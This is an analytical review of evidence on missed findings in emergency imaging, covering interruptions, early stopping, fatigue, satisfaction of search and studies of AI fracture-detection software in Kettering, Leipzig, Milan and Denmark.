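Experiments in which students look for artificial nodules provide limited evidence about a night on call. Balint and colleagues studied real errors by comparing 13 months of telephone logs from a children's hospital with the discrepancies that senior radiologists found in residents' overnight reports. AHRQ PSNet's *Do telephone call interruptions have an impact on radiology resident diagnostic accuracy?* (2016) summarises the result as more diagnostic errors with more frequent interruptions. However, the 41 shifts with a major discrepancy averaged 48.6 calls, compared with 44.0 on shifts without one, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.058).

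The stronger result concerns the hour before the resident wrote the report, which averaged 4.23 calls when the report was discrepant and 3.24 on shifts without a discrepancy. Each extra call in that hour raised the odds of a major discrepancy by 12%. *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making* understates this effect by describing it as a 12% difference between interrupted and uninterrupted residents. If the effect compounds, three extra calls would raise the odds by about 40%.

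However, the figure of 3.24 calls seems to describe a typical hour on shifts without a discrepancy, which had 44.0 calls in 14 hours, or 3.1 an hour. Typical hours include quiet ones with few reports. Residents write most of their reports when many patients are arriving, which is also when the telephone rings most, so the hour before a correct report may have had more than 3.24 calls too. A very ill child with a confusing X-ray might also prompt both extra calls and an error. Comparing discrepant reports with correct ones from the same night, matched for the type of image, would largely address both problems. The study's results are consistent with telephone calls causing errors, but also with busy hours causing both.

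### Experiments with radiologists

In an experiment the researcher decides which cases to interrupt, so a busy hour cannot be the explanation. Drew and colleagues gave 18 radiologists at the University of Utah a list of 11 cases and 45 minutes to read them. Four were difficult CT scans with findings that radiologists had missed in practice. About three minutes into two of these four, the telephone rang. A recorded message asked the radiologist to find another patient with abdominal pain and interpret that scan, which took 2.2 minutes on average. Different radiologists had different cases interrupted, and the researchers compared each interrupted case with an uninterrupted one just before or after it:

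| | Interrupted | Not interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| First call: reading time | 11.1 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| First call: correct diagnosis | 44% | 61% |
| Second call: reading time | 7.0 minutes | 7.1 minutes |
| Second call: correct diagnosis | 47% | 41% |

The first call added more than two minutes to the case, and the second added no time. Some of those two minutes may not have been due to resuming the case, because the researchers started timing the interruption only when the radiologist opened the second patient's scan. Any time spent answering the telephone and looking for that patient therefore counted as time on the original case.

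Neither difference in accuracy was statistically significant. In *What is the cost of interrupting a radiologist?* (2018), a University of Utah statement published by Medical Xpress, Drew says that interruption "didn't change the error rate at all", which is too strong. The percentages appear to come from 18 readings in each condition for the first call and 17 for the second. Across both calls, the radiologists were right on about 46% of interrupted cases and 51% of uninterrupted ones. With so few readings, the true effect on accuracy could be anywhere from a fall of about 29 percentage points to a rise of about 18.

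One case, a chest CT with a fractured breastbone, suggests how a miss could happen. Six of the ten radiologists who read it without interruption found the fracture, compared with one of the eight who took a call. Five of those eight never looked near the breastbone, and two of the other ten didn't either, which is consistent with skipping a region. But Drew and colleagues noticed the pattern only after the experiment, and they advise caution. Their test of the difference in detection gave p = 0.042, while Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives about 0.07.

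The eye tracking gave a more consistent result. After an interruption, the radiologists spent more of their time looking at the dictation screen and less looking at the scan. Drew and colleagues think they were using the half-finished report as a reminder of what they had already examined. That seems a sensible way to recover, but the report contains only what they had dictated. An emergency clinician glancing at a wrist X-ray may have no such report to consult.

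In a second experiment, a research assistant interrupted 16 radiologists in person and asked them to fill in a short questionnaire. This caused no significant delay, though they again looked towards the dictation screen. The cases contained no critical findings, so the experiment could not show whether the radiologists would have missed any.

Wynn and colleagues found that interruptions affected accuracy. They showed 30 chest X-rays to 23 radiologists, 11 of them residents, and asked whether each showed a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). Ten X-rays were normal, ten had an obvious pneumothorax and ten had a subtle one. They interrupted each radiologist during three X-rays of each type with a 30-second task, which was to find a hidden letter T and say which way it was turned.

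Interrupted readings took longer (p = 0.032). Interruption made the radiologists less accurate on the subtle cases (p = 0.034) and more accurate on the normal ones (p = 0.038). They had become more willing to call an X-ray normal, which lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. A reader who had forgotten a faint suspicion would do the same, whether or not the suspicion was right. The p-values are all fairly close to 0.05, and each radiologist had only three interrupted X-rays of each type, so the finding needs repeating.

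In *A global and local perspective of interruption frequency* (Radović, Rieger and Manzey, 2022), 150 participants did a simulated medical search. They were less accurate after an interruption when there was a target to find, but interruption did not reduce accuracy when there was no target.

### Why the results differ

Chance could account for much of the disagreement. Drew and colleagues could have missed a large effect on accuracy, and Wynn and colleagues' result could have arisen by chance.

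The difficulty of the cases probably matters too. A reader who returns to an X-ray with an obvious pneumothorax will see it immediately, so forgetting does no harm. A subtle one may need a patient search, or a second look that the reader no longer remembers planning. Averaging easy and hard cases together would hide any harm in the hard ones. The number of findings also matters. Williams and Drew's scans had several nodules spread through the lung, while most of Drew and colleagues' cases had one or two important findings. If a reader skipped one region in one of those cases, that region would often contain nothing abnormal, so the experiment would need many more cases to detect any harm.

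Williams and Drew suggest that their students avoided extra misses by taking longer. The students had no time limit, so they could search a region twice and still search the rest of the lung. A radiologist with a queue of cases may not be able to do this. But time cannot be the whole explanation, because Wynn and colleagues' radiologists also took longer and still missed more of the subtle cases. Alajaji and colleagues added time pressure to one of their three experiments, in which residents diagnosed patients from written descriptions. Interruption did not reduce accuracy in any of the three. However, the time-pressure experiment had only 30 participants, and diagnosing a written case requires reasoning about facts on a page, without having to remember which parts of an image one has searched.

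The experiments also used different interruptions. Looking for a hidden letter, or reading a second patient's scan, uses the same visual and spatial memory as the original search. A questionnaire uses less of that memory, which may be why Drew and colleagues found no delay in their second experiment. Studies have produced conflicting results on the effect of more demanding interruptions. Seeligmüller, Wolfe and Röer (2026), in *A registered report on interruptions during visual search*, point out that these studies have often failed to separate an interruption's visual demands from its mental demands.

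The reader's target may also matter. Alonso, Lavelle and Drew (2021), in *The performance costs of interruption during visual search*, found that interruptions did more harm when the target changed with each search than when it stayed the same. The radiologists in Wynn and colleagues' study always looked for a pneumothorax. An emergency clinician might look for a wrist fracture, then pneumonia, then a swallowed coin, and after an interruption has to remember both the current target and where they were in the image.

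In other respects, the experiments were less disruptive than real work. Some of Drew and colleagues' radiologists said that the interruptions were mild by their standards, and that concentrating was much harder after more than one interruption during the same case. They also said that having to leave the reading room sometimes made them start a case again, which nobody did in the experiment. But radiologists interrupt and resume their work every day, and may have become good at it.

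There is little direct evidence from emergency departments on how interruptions affect the reading of images. *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work* (Klanjšek, Marin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies, only one of which directly examined task errors.

### The next patient

An interruption makes a scan take longer to read, even if the radiologist still reads it correctly. In the Medical Xpress article, the University of Utah argues that interrupted radiologists must either read fewer cases or work longer hours. On this view, a call that interrupts the reading of one patient's scan makes the next patient wait, even if the first patient is unharmed.

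Most of the time lost to a phone call is spent on the call itself. The calls in Yu and colleagues' study took 108 minutes a night. If each of the roughly 40 incoming calls also delayed a scan by 14 seconds, as in Williams and Drew's first experiment, the delays would add about nine minutes. If each delay were 2.3 minutes, as for the first call in Drew and colleagues' experiment, they would add about an hour and a half. The true figure is probably closer to nine minutes, because the second call in that experiment caused no delay and some calls come when the radiologist is not reading.

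How much the next patient waits depends on how busy the radiologist already is. If scans arrive at random and one radiologist reads them in order, a standard formula for the average wait before reading begins is

W = λS² / (1 − λS)

where S is the average time each scan takes and λ is the number of scans that arrive per minute. With three scans an hour and ten minutes for each, the average wait is 10 minutes. If interruptions add one minute to each scan, it rises to about 13. With five scans an hour, the same extra minute raises the wait from 50 minutes to about two hours.

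The second result overstates what would happen on a real night, because the formula applies to a queue that has run at the same pace for a long time. A rush usually ends before the queue gets that long, and urgent scans go to the front. But the result shows why a delay that hardly matters on a quiet night can matter a lot on a busy one.

The argument also assumes that radiologists keep reading at the same speed, but they may hurry instead. In the Australian study, tasks with one interruption took about twice as long as tasks with none, but longer tasks also offer more opportunities for interruption. After Westbrook and colleagues allowed for this, interrupted tasks were shorter than expected. The doctors may have rushed to make up time, though they may also have refused interruptions during long or complex tasks. If they rushed, they gave less time to the patient whose care they had just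 resumed. The radiologists studied by Drew and colleagues may have done the same, since they looked less at the scan after an interruption.

A radiologist could also hurry through the next case. This might have affected Drew and colleagues' results, because the uninterrupted case they used for comparison sometimes came straight after the interrupted one. If radiologists rushed that case because of the 45-minute limit, part of the apparent delay came from a shorter reading of the comparison case. Comparing cases read just after an interruption with cases read just before one would test this, ideally with enough abnormal scans to measure missed findings as well as reading time.

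Interruptions also benefit some patients. Klanjšek and colleagues found several studies in which interruptions brought useful clinical information or helped staff coordinate care. A call that makes one patient wait two more minutes may let an emergency physician start treating another, and measuring only the delay would miss that benefit.

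## Why do readers stop searching too early?

Every reader has to stop searching an image at some point, and it can make sense to stop sooner when other patients are waiting. But stopping early accounts for only some of the findings that readers miss. In many experiments, readers looked straight at an abnormality and still did not report it.

### When it is worth stopping

Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s. He argued that people settle for a good-enough option because they usually lack the time and information to find the best one. For someone reading an image, we can turn this idea into a stopping rule. The reader keeps searching while

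p × V > c

where p is the chance that another second will reveal a new finding, V is the value of that finding and c is the cost of the second. The chance p falls as the search goes on, because a fracture that nobody has spotted after a careful look probably isn't there.

No clinician does this calculation, and Simon thought that people rarely could. A clinician might instead stop after finding a plausible answer in the image. The rule is still useful because it identifies when stopping would be sensible.

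Suppose that one wrist X-ray in ten shows a fracture, and that a clinician who hasn't yet found it has a 10% chance of spotting it in each further second. With four patients waiting, a second of searching costs four seconds of waiting in total. With 12 patients waiting, it costs 12. We can measure the value of finding the fracture on the same scale, as the amount of waiting it would be worth accepting in exchange. The rule then gives these results:

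| Value of finding the fracture | Patients waiting | Search ends after | Fractures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour of waiting | 4 | 22 seconds | 10% |
| 1 hour of waiting | 12 | 12 seconds | 28% |
| 10 hours of waiting | 4 | 44 seconds | 1% |
| 10 hours of waiting | 12 | 34 seconds | 3% |

All the numbers in this example are invented. The clinician is equally skilled in every row, but a full waiting room nearly triples the share of fractures missed. If missing a fracture is as bad as an hour of waiting, stopping early is still the better choice. Stopping after 12 seconds instead of 22 saves the 12 waiting patients a total of about 110 seconds per X-ray, while the harm from the extra missed fractures is equivalent to 66 seconds of waiting. A clinician who weighs the two in this way but underestimates the harm of a missed fracture will stop too soon.

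Satisficing is easy to confuse with missing a second injury after finding the first, settling on a diagnosis too quickly, or missing findings because they are rare. These can occur together, but they have different causes and require different evidence.

### Missing the second fracture

In *satisfaction of search*, finding one abnormality makes a reader more likely to miss another. The name comes from a 1960s theory that radiologists felt satisfied after the first finding and stopped searching. Researchers now use the term for the missed second finding, whether or not the reader stopped early.

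*Perceptual errors in pediatric radiology* (Taylor, 2017) cites a study by Ashman and colleagues of bone X-rays with several findings. Readers detected about 78% of first findings, but only about 40% of second and third ones. Part of this gap may be an artefact. If "first" means whichever finding the reader spotted first, later findings will tend to be the harder ones. Even if a patient had two equally difficult fractures, each with a 50% chance of detection regardless of the other, readers would find at least one 75% of the time and both only 25% of the time. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar bias in psychology experiments. When researchers corrected for it, the effect shrank but did not disappear.

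A fairer test uses the same subtle fracture with and without another injury. In *Missed fractures resulting from satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, El-Khoury and colleagues (1994) assembled 65 simulated trauma patients from real patients' X-rays. Forty-six had a subtle fracture. In one version it was the patient's only fracture, and in the other a second X-ray showed a different fracture. Readers were significantly less accurate on the subtle fracture when they had reported the other fracture.

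The stopping rule suggests that this effect should be stronger after a serious injury. If a patient needs surgery on a broken pelvis, finding a cracked finger may change little that day. *Gaze dwell times on acute trauma injuries* (Berbaum, 2001) found this pattern, with an effect after major fractures and none after minor ones, but only 10 radiologists took part, reading 10 simulated patients. *Satisfaction of Search in Multitrauma Patients* (Berbaum, El-Khoury and colleagues, 2007) used 70 simulated patients and found the reverse. Minor fractures substantially reduced the detection of subtle ones elsewhere, while major fractures had no such effect on 12 radiology readers or on 17 orthopaedic readers.

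In the 2007 experiment, the major injury was usually on a CT scan and the subtle fracture on an X-ray, so the change of image type might have made readers start afresh. *Satisfaction of search for subtle skeletal fractures* later used X-rays for both and also found no effect after serious injuries. On balance, it seems that a minor fracture can distract a reader from another fracture, and that a major one does so less reliably.

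Adamo and colleagues compare three explanations for why readers miss a second target after finding a first. Each has some support, but none accounts for all the results. Readers may stop too early, and people who spend less time searching after a first find do miss more second targets. Readers may also become primed to look for more of what they have just found. In simulated baggage searches, people missed fewer second items when both items were identical, such as two pistols, than when they differed. Finally, the first find may use up attention and working memory. People who looked at a second target within about half a second of the first were more likely to miss it, and they did better when the first target disappeared from the screen once they had found it.

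### Settling on a diagnosis

*Premature closure* means accepting a diagnosis before checking it properly. It can happen even when the doctor has searched the whole image. For example, a doctor might examine every bone in a wrist X-ray, decide the patient has a sprain, and never request the view that would have shown the fracture.

*Medicolegal Pitfalls in Management of Shoulder Dislocations* describes an emergency physician who found a fracture near the top of a man's arm and discharged him without noticing that the shoulder was also dislocated. The article presents this as satisfaction of search. The case fits premature closure just as well, since the fracture seemed to explain the man's pain. We cannot tell from a case report whether the doctor failed to see the dislocation or stopped considering that there might be one.

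Premature closure is difficult to test by experiment because the researcher has to know when the reader made up their mind. The nearest evidence concerns how the clinical question directs a search. Taylor describes a study in which radiologists looked at chest X-rays with one collarbone removed, and about 60% failed to notice. When the researchers gave a relevant history, such as a check for cancer that had spread, 83% spotted the missing bone. Its absence was just as visible without the history, but radiologists looking for lung disease had little reason to check the collarbones.

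Taylor also shows an X-ray taken to check the position of a premature baby's feeding tube. The tube was in the right place, and the radiologist missed a healing fracture of the upper arm at the edge of the image. An emergency clinician who opens a chest X-ray to look for pneumonia could make a similar mistake by closing it as soon as the lungs look clear.

### Rare findings

People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found a similar *low-prevalence effect* among radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists missed 30% of cancers that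 the researchers had added to ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare, compared with 12% in a test where half of the cases had cancer.

The stopping rule predicts part of the rise in missed abnormalities when they are rare. In the wrist example, suppose four patients are waiting and finding a fracture is worth ten hours of patients' waiting time. If the share of X-rays with a fracture falls from 10% to 1%, the search should end after 21 seconds instead of 44, and the share of fractures missed rises from 1% to 11%. Readers may also become less willing to call a doubtful shape abnormal when they expect most images to be normal.

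Neither experiment used trauma images. Fractures are common among emergency X-rays, so the effect should matter less for an ordinary wrist fracture than for an unusual dislocation of the small wrist bones or a small bleed on one head scan among many normal ones. Readers may also have been more vigilant than usual in most of the experiments described here, because these included far more abnormal cases than a reader would meet in practice.

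### Looking without seeing

Researchers use eye trackers, which record where a reader looks and for how long, to divide missed findings into three kinds. In a *search error*, the reader never looks at the abnormality. In a *recognition error*, the reader looks at it too briefly to recognise it. In a *decision error*, the reader looks for long enough but does not report it. Stopping early causes search errors, and hurrying can also cause recognition errors.

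On X-rays, search errors seem to cause only a minority of misses. Adamo and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. In *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum found that radiologists missed more abnormalities on chest X-rays when an artificial nodule was added. The nodule did not reduce the time they spent looking at the abnormalities they missed, which averaged 7.80 seconds with the nodule and 7.45 seconds without it.

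The 2001 trauma experiment is even harder to reconcile with the idea that satisfied readers stop too early. After seeing a fracture, the radiologists spent less time on the patient's remaining X-rays. But this was apparently not why they missed the subtle fractures, because their misses after major fractures did not come from failing to scan those X-rays properly.

In the displays that psychologists use, which are simpler than medical images, people never look at about half of the second targets they miss. Adamo and colleagues suggest that radiologists avoid some of these errors on X-rays because they know where abnormalities tend to appear. CT scans may be different because they contain many more places to overlook, such as the broken breastbone in Drew and colleagues' telephone experiment.

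The boundary between recognition and decision errors is less certain. Taylor puts it at 0.48 seconds of looking, while other researchers have used about one second. A single boundary cannot suit every abnormality, since an obvious fracture takes less time to recognise than a faint one. Readers can also look at something without attending to it. In an experiment that Taylor describes, 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules, and more than 80% failed to notice a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, although most of them had looked straight at it.

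Broader classifications are just as hard to compare. Taylor attributes between 48% and 80% of diagnostic errors in radiology to perception. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, write that errors of interpretation form the largest group, reaching 74% for some types of imaging. The difference may partly come from how reviewers label errors. If a radiologist looks at a faint fracture line for two seconds and moves on, one reviewer might call that an error of perception and another an error of interpretation.

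### What tired readers do

Hanna, Zygmont and colleagues (2018) found in *The Effects of Fatigue from Overnight Shifts on Radiology Search Patterns* that radiologists took longer over bone X-rays after a night shift than after a day shift, and were less accurate. If tiredness made them stop too early, they should have spent less time on each image. Across all their readings, the 12 radiologists, seven of them residents, found 124 of 180 fractures after a day shift and 108 after a night shift. False alarms rose from 4 to 7 in 60 readings of normal X-rays.

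The residents' eye movements changed most. Their gaze paused about 62 times per X-ray after a day shift and about 118 times after a night shift. For senior radiologists the number rose from 70 to 86. When tired, the radiologists searched for longer but spent less time looking at the fractures they missed (0.55 seconds, compared with 0.69) and more time looking at the ones they reported (0.84 seconds, compared with 0.72). Both averages for missed fractures fall between 0.48 seconds and one second, so a typical miss counts as a decision error if the boundary is 0.48 seconds and a recognition error if it is one second.

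The daytime session took place at four in the afternoon, near the end of a nine-hour shift, so the study compared tired radiologists with very tired ones and may understate the harm. The radiologists had no time limit and knew that someone was recording their eye movements. Hanna and colleagues contrast their result with a study of CT colonography in which radiologists read the last five cases 29% faster than the first five. They suggest that a night shift makes people sleepy, while a long day makes them impatient. They also think a tired radiologist who has to keep up the usual pace might do even worse.

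Tired readers seem to cut their searches short when a patient has many injuries. Krupinski and Schartz, in *Effect of fatigue on reading computed tomography examination*, studied radiologists reading trauma CT scans. Rested readers spent longer on a scan as the number of injuries increased, but tired readers did not. Both took the same time on scans without fractures. The difference was greatest when the patient had both a major injury and a subtle fracture, which is when extra searching would be most useful. However, fatigue and additional injuries had separate effects on detection, so the shorter searches do not necessarily explain the misses.

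*The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search* (2017) reached a similar conclusion about chest X-rays. Adding a nodule reduced correct detections of other abnormalities from 39% to 33% and false alarms from 10% to 5%. This suggests readers had become more reluctant to report anything further, rather than worse at telling normal from abnormal. The effect of fatigue is more worrying, because it reduced correct detections more than false alarms.

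A day's work makes readers less accurate in some studies but not all, and experience may offer some protection. *Fatigue in radiology* describes an experiment in which 40 radiologists and residents looked for fractures before and after a day's work. Their accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. According to *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, residents became worse at detecting lung nodules on CT after a day of reading, but senior radiologists did not.

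### Bias or a sensible use of time?

Stopping early is sometimes reasonable. A clinician who spends an extra minute on every normal-looking wrist makes other patients wait, including some who may be seriously ill. Searching less when findings are rare also saves time and does little harm, provided that the rare findings are not dangerous. Adamo and colleagues report that people search for longer when they expect another target, which suggests that they adjust their effort to what they think they will find.

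But a reader who follows a sensible rule for when to stop can still stop too early if they underestimate the risk of missing a fracture. Emergency clinicians often do not learn which fractures they missed, because another clinic finds them or the patient never comes back. Without that feedback, they may believe that a short search is safer than it is. They can see the full waiting room, but they usually do not see the later harm from a missed injury. Finding one fracture can also be a reason to keep looking rather than stop, because a fall that broke one bone may well have broken another.

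The rule also does little to explain why a reader looks at a fracture and fails to recognise it. An extra ten seconds might allow a second look, but the tired radiologists in Hanna and colleagues' experiment took an extra 11 seconds and still missed more. Early stopping is probably a reasonable response to scarce time, though one that readers cannot calibrate well. Failure to recognise a fracture is a separate problem that more time alone may not fix.

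### What emergency departments add

Most of the evidence on how searches end comes from laboratories. The trauma experiments used simulated patients, and the gaze studies recorded radiologists or volunteers, not emergency physicians or nurses with other patients to see. None of these studies varied the number of people waiting, so the central prediction of the stopping rule remains untested in emergency imaging.

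Hospital records show which injuries readers missed, but researchers have to infer why. Health Imaging's *3 factors that lead to missed injuries in multi-trauma CT patients* reports a study by Banaste and colleagues in which readers missed 8.8% of injuries on the first reading. They were more likely to miss an injury in patients with more than two injured parts of the body, and Banaste and colleagues suggest satisfaction of search as one explanation. But readers also have more chances to miss an injury when a patient has more of them. Even without satisfaction of search, readers who missed each injury independently 8.8% of the time would have a 37% chance of missing at least one in a patient with five injuries.

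Classifying errors afterwards has a similar weakness. Iannessi and colleagues reproduce a breakdown by Kim and Mansfield that attributes 22% of radiological errors to satisfaction of search and 42% to "underreading", which means missing a visible finding. A reviewer can see that the report mentions one abnormality and omits another, but can't tell from the report alone whether the reader would have found the second if the first had not been there.

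## Do automated second readers reduce missed injuries in emergency departments?

Automated second readers help clinicians find more fractures in experiments, but there is no good evidence yet that they reduce missed injuries in working emergency departments. In hospitals that have tried them, errors usually fell a little, but the studies were too small to show whether the software caused the drop.

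Researchers have tested this software in three ways. Some run it on a set of X-rays and count its errors, without involving a clinician. In reader studies, clinicians interpret the same X-rays with and without the software. Field studies record what happens to patients when a department starts using it. Software that makes few errors on its own may still do little for patients, because clinicians may ignore a correct result, and finding an extra fracture may not change the treatment.

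### The software on its own

Al Hajaj, Soliman and colleagues (2026), in *From subtle breaks to missed diagnoses*, compared RBfracture with the radiology reports on 2,054 limb examinations at Kettering General Hospital in England:

| | Fracture in the report | No fracture in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Software detects a fracture | 509 | 58 |
| Software detects no fracture | 54 | 1,433 |

These counts give a sensitivity of 90.4% (the article reports 89.9%, which does not match its own counts) and a specificity of 96.1%. About one in ten positive results was a false alarm, and about one in 28 negative results was a missed fracture.

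Fifty of the 54 fractures the software missed were subtle or barely displaced, and the wrist and ankle were common sites. Clinicians also find such fractures difficult, so the software may be least helpful where they most need help. Most false alarms came from worn joints, artificial joints and the growth plates in children's bones.

The data from Al Hajaj and colleagues do not establish their conclusion that the misses mattered more to patients than the false alarms. Three patients with a missed fracture were admitted to hospital, compared with six who had a false alarm. The study does not show that any clinician acted on the software's result, and someone with a badly worn hip might need admission because they cannot walk, whatever the software detected.

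A program's accuracy also depends on whether its doubtful results are counted as fractures, which an emergency clinician must decide each time a dashed box marks one on the screen. *Multivendor comparison study of artificial intelligence software for automated fracture detection* tested several programs on children's X-rays. On the lower leg, not counting doubtful results as fractures lowered the sensitivity of a program called BoneView from 91.8% to 85.9% and raised its specificity from 97.9% to 99.6%. RBfracture's sensitivity fell by eight percentage points.

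### Clinicians reading with the software

Bonde, Kjærgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Hip fracture detection on radiographs using an artificial intelligence-based support tool*, asked eight junior doctors in Denmark to read 246 hip examinations with and without software. With the software, their average sensitivity rose from 89% to 94%, and seven of the eight found more fractures. Specificity barely changed, rising from 90% to 91%.

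On its own, the software had a sensitivity of 99% but a specificity of only 73%, so it raised a false alarm for about one normal hip in four. The doctors evidently dismissed most of these alarms. They also dismissed some correct results, since they still missed 6% of the fractures while the software alone missed 1%.

Ziegner, Pape and colleagues (2025), in *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, found a smaller gain. Three residents in Leipzig read 1,672 X-ray examinations of injured children. They gave a diagnosis, saw RBfracture's result and then reconsidered:

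| | Residents alone | Residents with software | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| Specificity | 91% | 92% | 83% |

With the software, the average number of fractures a resident missed fell from 129 to 100. It led residents to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of cases and to abandon a right one in 1.5%, a net gain of 2.6 percentage points. Sensitivity rose from 78% to 84% for the resident who started lowest, but only from 83% to 85% for another of the three.

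The largest gain was in Ruitenbeek and colleagues' study of 1,500 patients at hospitals in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. According to AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* (2026), RBfracture raised the sensitivity of 12 radiologists and emergency physicians by 11 percentage points without reducing specificity. Used alone, the software had a sensitivity of 80% to 86%, lower than in Kettering or Leipzig. AuntMinnie gives both sensitivity and specificity as fractions of 500 at each hospital. That cannot be right if each hospital contributed 500 patients, because sensitivity covers only patients with fractures and specificity only those without.

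In some respects, reader studies test the software under favourable conditions. The Leipzig residents had no time limit and had to commit to a reading before seeing the software's result. In an emergency department, the clinician may see the software's boxes immediately and have several people waiting.

The choice of images also matters. The Leipzig examinations were consecutive cases, but researchers often choose a set with many fractures. ISRCTN's *FRACT-AI* (2024) describes a publicly funded English study in which clinicians read 500 X-rays, half of them with a fracture. In Kettering the share was 27%. If a program has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, about 95% of its positive results are correct when half of the X-rays show a fracture, and about 87% are correct when 27% do. A clinician who learned how far to trust the program on the first set would trust it slightly too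 much in the department.

### Alternate days in Leipzig

The Leipzig hospital later tried a program from another company, Milvue, on real shifts, making it available every second day from April to September 2025. *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection* (Deffaa, Pape and colleagues, 2026) covers children with suspected limb injuries who came in between 4.30 p.m. and 7.30 a.m., when surgical residents with three months to four years of experience read the X-rays. At least two paediatric radiologists reviewed every examination the next day.

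| | Software off | Software on |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 405 | 262 |
| Diagnosis revised the next day | 35 (8.6%) | 15 (5.7%) |
| Treatment changed as a result | 8 (2.0%) | 1 (0.4%) |
| Resident consulted a senior doctor | 14.3% | 12.5% |
| Median time in the department | 2.3 hours | 2.4 hours |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The risk of a revised diagnosis was 34% lower with the software, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 63% reduction to a 19% increase. Deffaa and colleagues estimated an 86% probability that the software had reduced revisions at all.

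Revisions fell by 2.9 percentage points, close to the net gain of 2.6 points in the reader study at the same hospital. The interval is so wide that the match may be a coincidence, but there is no sign that the benefit disappeared once the residents were working with real patients.

Turning the software on and off on alternating days is a fairly strong design, because the schedule does not affect when children break their arms. However, faults in the hospital's computer systems made the software unavailable on about 16 days, and the researchers counted those examinations with the "off" group. Only 44% of eligible patients took part. The residents also knew whether the software was on, which might have affected whom they asked to join on a hectic evening.

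### Night shifts in Milan

In *Fracture Detection on Bone Radiographs*, Albano, Vignati and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger group of patients at an orthopaedic hospital in Milan. No radiologist works there at night, so an orthopaedist with 5 to 30 years of experience reads the X-rays, with help from residents. A radiologist reviews them in the morning. The orthopaedists began using BoneView in February 2025.

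In the five months before that, the hospital recalled 31 of 13,813 patients (0.22%). In the five months after, it recalled 27 of 14,842 (0.18%, p = 0.42). Recalls for a fracture that the orthopaedist had missed altogether fell from 16 to 13. The later reading changed the treatment of nine patients in the first period and seven in the second, and none of the changes involved surgery. The article gives these treatment changes as 0.0006% and 0.0005% of patients, but nine in 13,813 is 0.065% and seven in 14,842 is 0.047%.

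A difference between the two periods can reflect changes other than the software. The first period was mostly autumn and winter, and the second mostly spring. The number of patients X-rayed each night also rose from about 90 to 99. If busier nights produce more errors, this increase would have hidden some of the software's benefit.

The radiologist could also see BoneView's boxes in the morning, which could have raised or lowered the number of recalls. Three patients returned for extra X-ray views in the second period, compared with none in the first. Albano and colleagues explain that the software had marked the suspicious areas in these cases, so it may have prompted some of the recalls that count against it. But if the software missed a fracture and both doctors accepted its result, the patient would not have been recalled.

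With 15 body parts compared, some will look better or worse by chance. Recalls for shoulder blade and rib fractures each fell from three to none, but recalls for forearm fractures rose from two to six.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

A p-value of 0.42 means that if the software made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as Milan's about 42% of the time. It does not mean there is a 42% probability that the software has no effect. Taken on their own, the Milan figures are compatible with anything from a 52% fall in recalls to a 36% rise.

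The interval is so wide because there were only 58 recalls. We can estimate how many patients a trial would need with a standard formula:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of patients in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the rates without and with the software. The value 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For Milan, p₁ is 0.00224 and p₂ is 0.00182, so n is about 176,000 and the trial would need 352,000 patients in all. The hospital would take about ten years to see that many patients at night.

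| Difference to detect | Rate without software | Rate with software | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls in Milan, as observed | 0.22% | 0.18% | 352,000 |
| Recalls in Milan, if software halved them | 0.22% | 0.11% | 42,000 |
| Revised diagnoses in Leipzig, as observed | 8.6% | 5.7% | 2,450 |

If the software reduces recalls by 19%, as the Milan figures suggest, a study of that size had about a one in eight chance of finding a significant difference. The software would have had to cut recalls by nearly 60% for the study to have an 80% chance of finding one. The result is therefore some evidence against a very large benefit, but almost none for or against a small one.

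Albano and colleagues acknowledge that their study was too small. They fairly conclude that it does not support using the software on their night shifts, but it also does not show that the software is useless there.

Even if the whole difference in Milan were real, the software would prevent one recall for every 2,350 patients, and most of those recalls would not have changed the treatment. A hospital could reasonably decide not to pay for this. In Leipzig, the equivalent figure is one revised diagnosis for every 34 examinations. Inexperienced readers make more errors, so the software has more to correct, and researchers need fewer patients to detect the improvement.

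For this reason, Deffaa and colleagues seem too pessimistic when they question whether a larger trial would be worth the effort. Their hospital had 1,515 eligible patients in six months, so it would reach 2,450 in about ten months if every eligible patient could take part. The trial would need somewhat more patients than that, because the calculation ignores similarities between patients seen on the same day or by the same doctor. The observed difference may also overstate the true one, and detecting a smaller difference would take more patients.

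### When clinicians can ignore the software

Software can improve a reading only if clinicians look at its result, and field studies often do not record whether they did. Jul, Dybdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, studied the RBfracture software at the emergency departments in Kolding and Vejle, Denmark. They compared February 2023, before its introduction, with February 2024, when it ran from 3 p.m. to 8 a.m., and February 2025, when it ran all day. The number of patients whose treatment changed after the daily review of X-rays did not differ significantly between the three months (p = 0.71).

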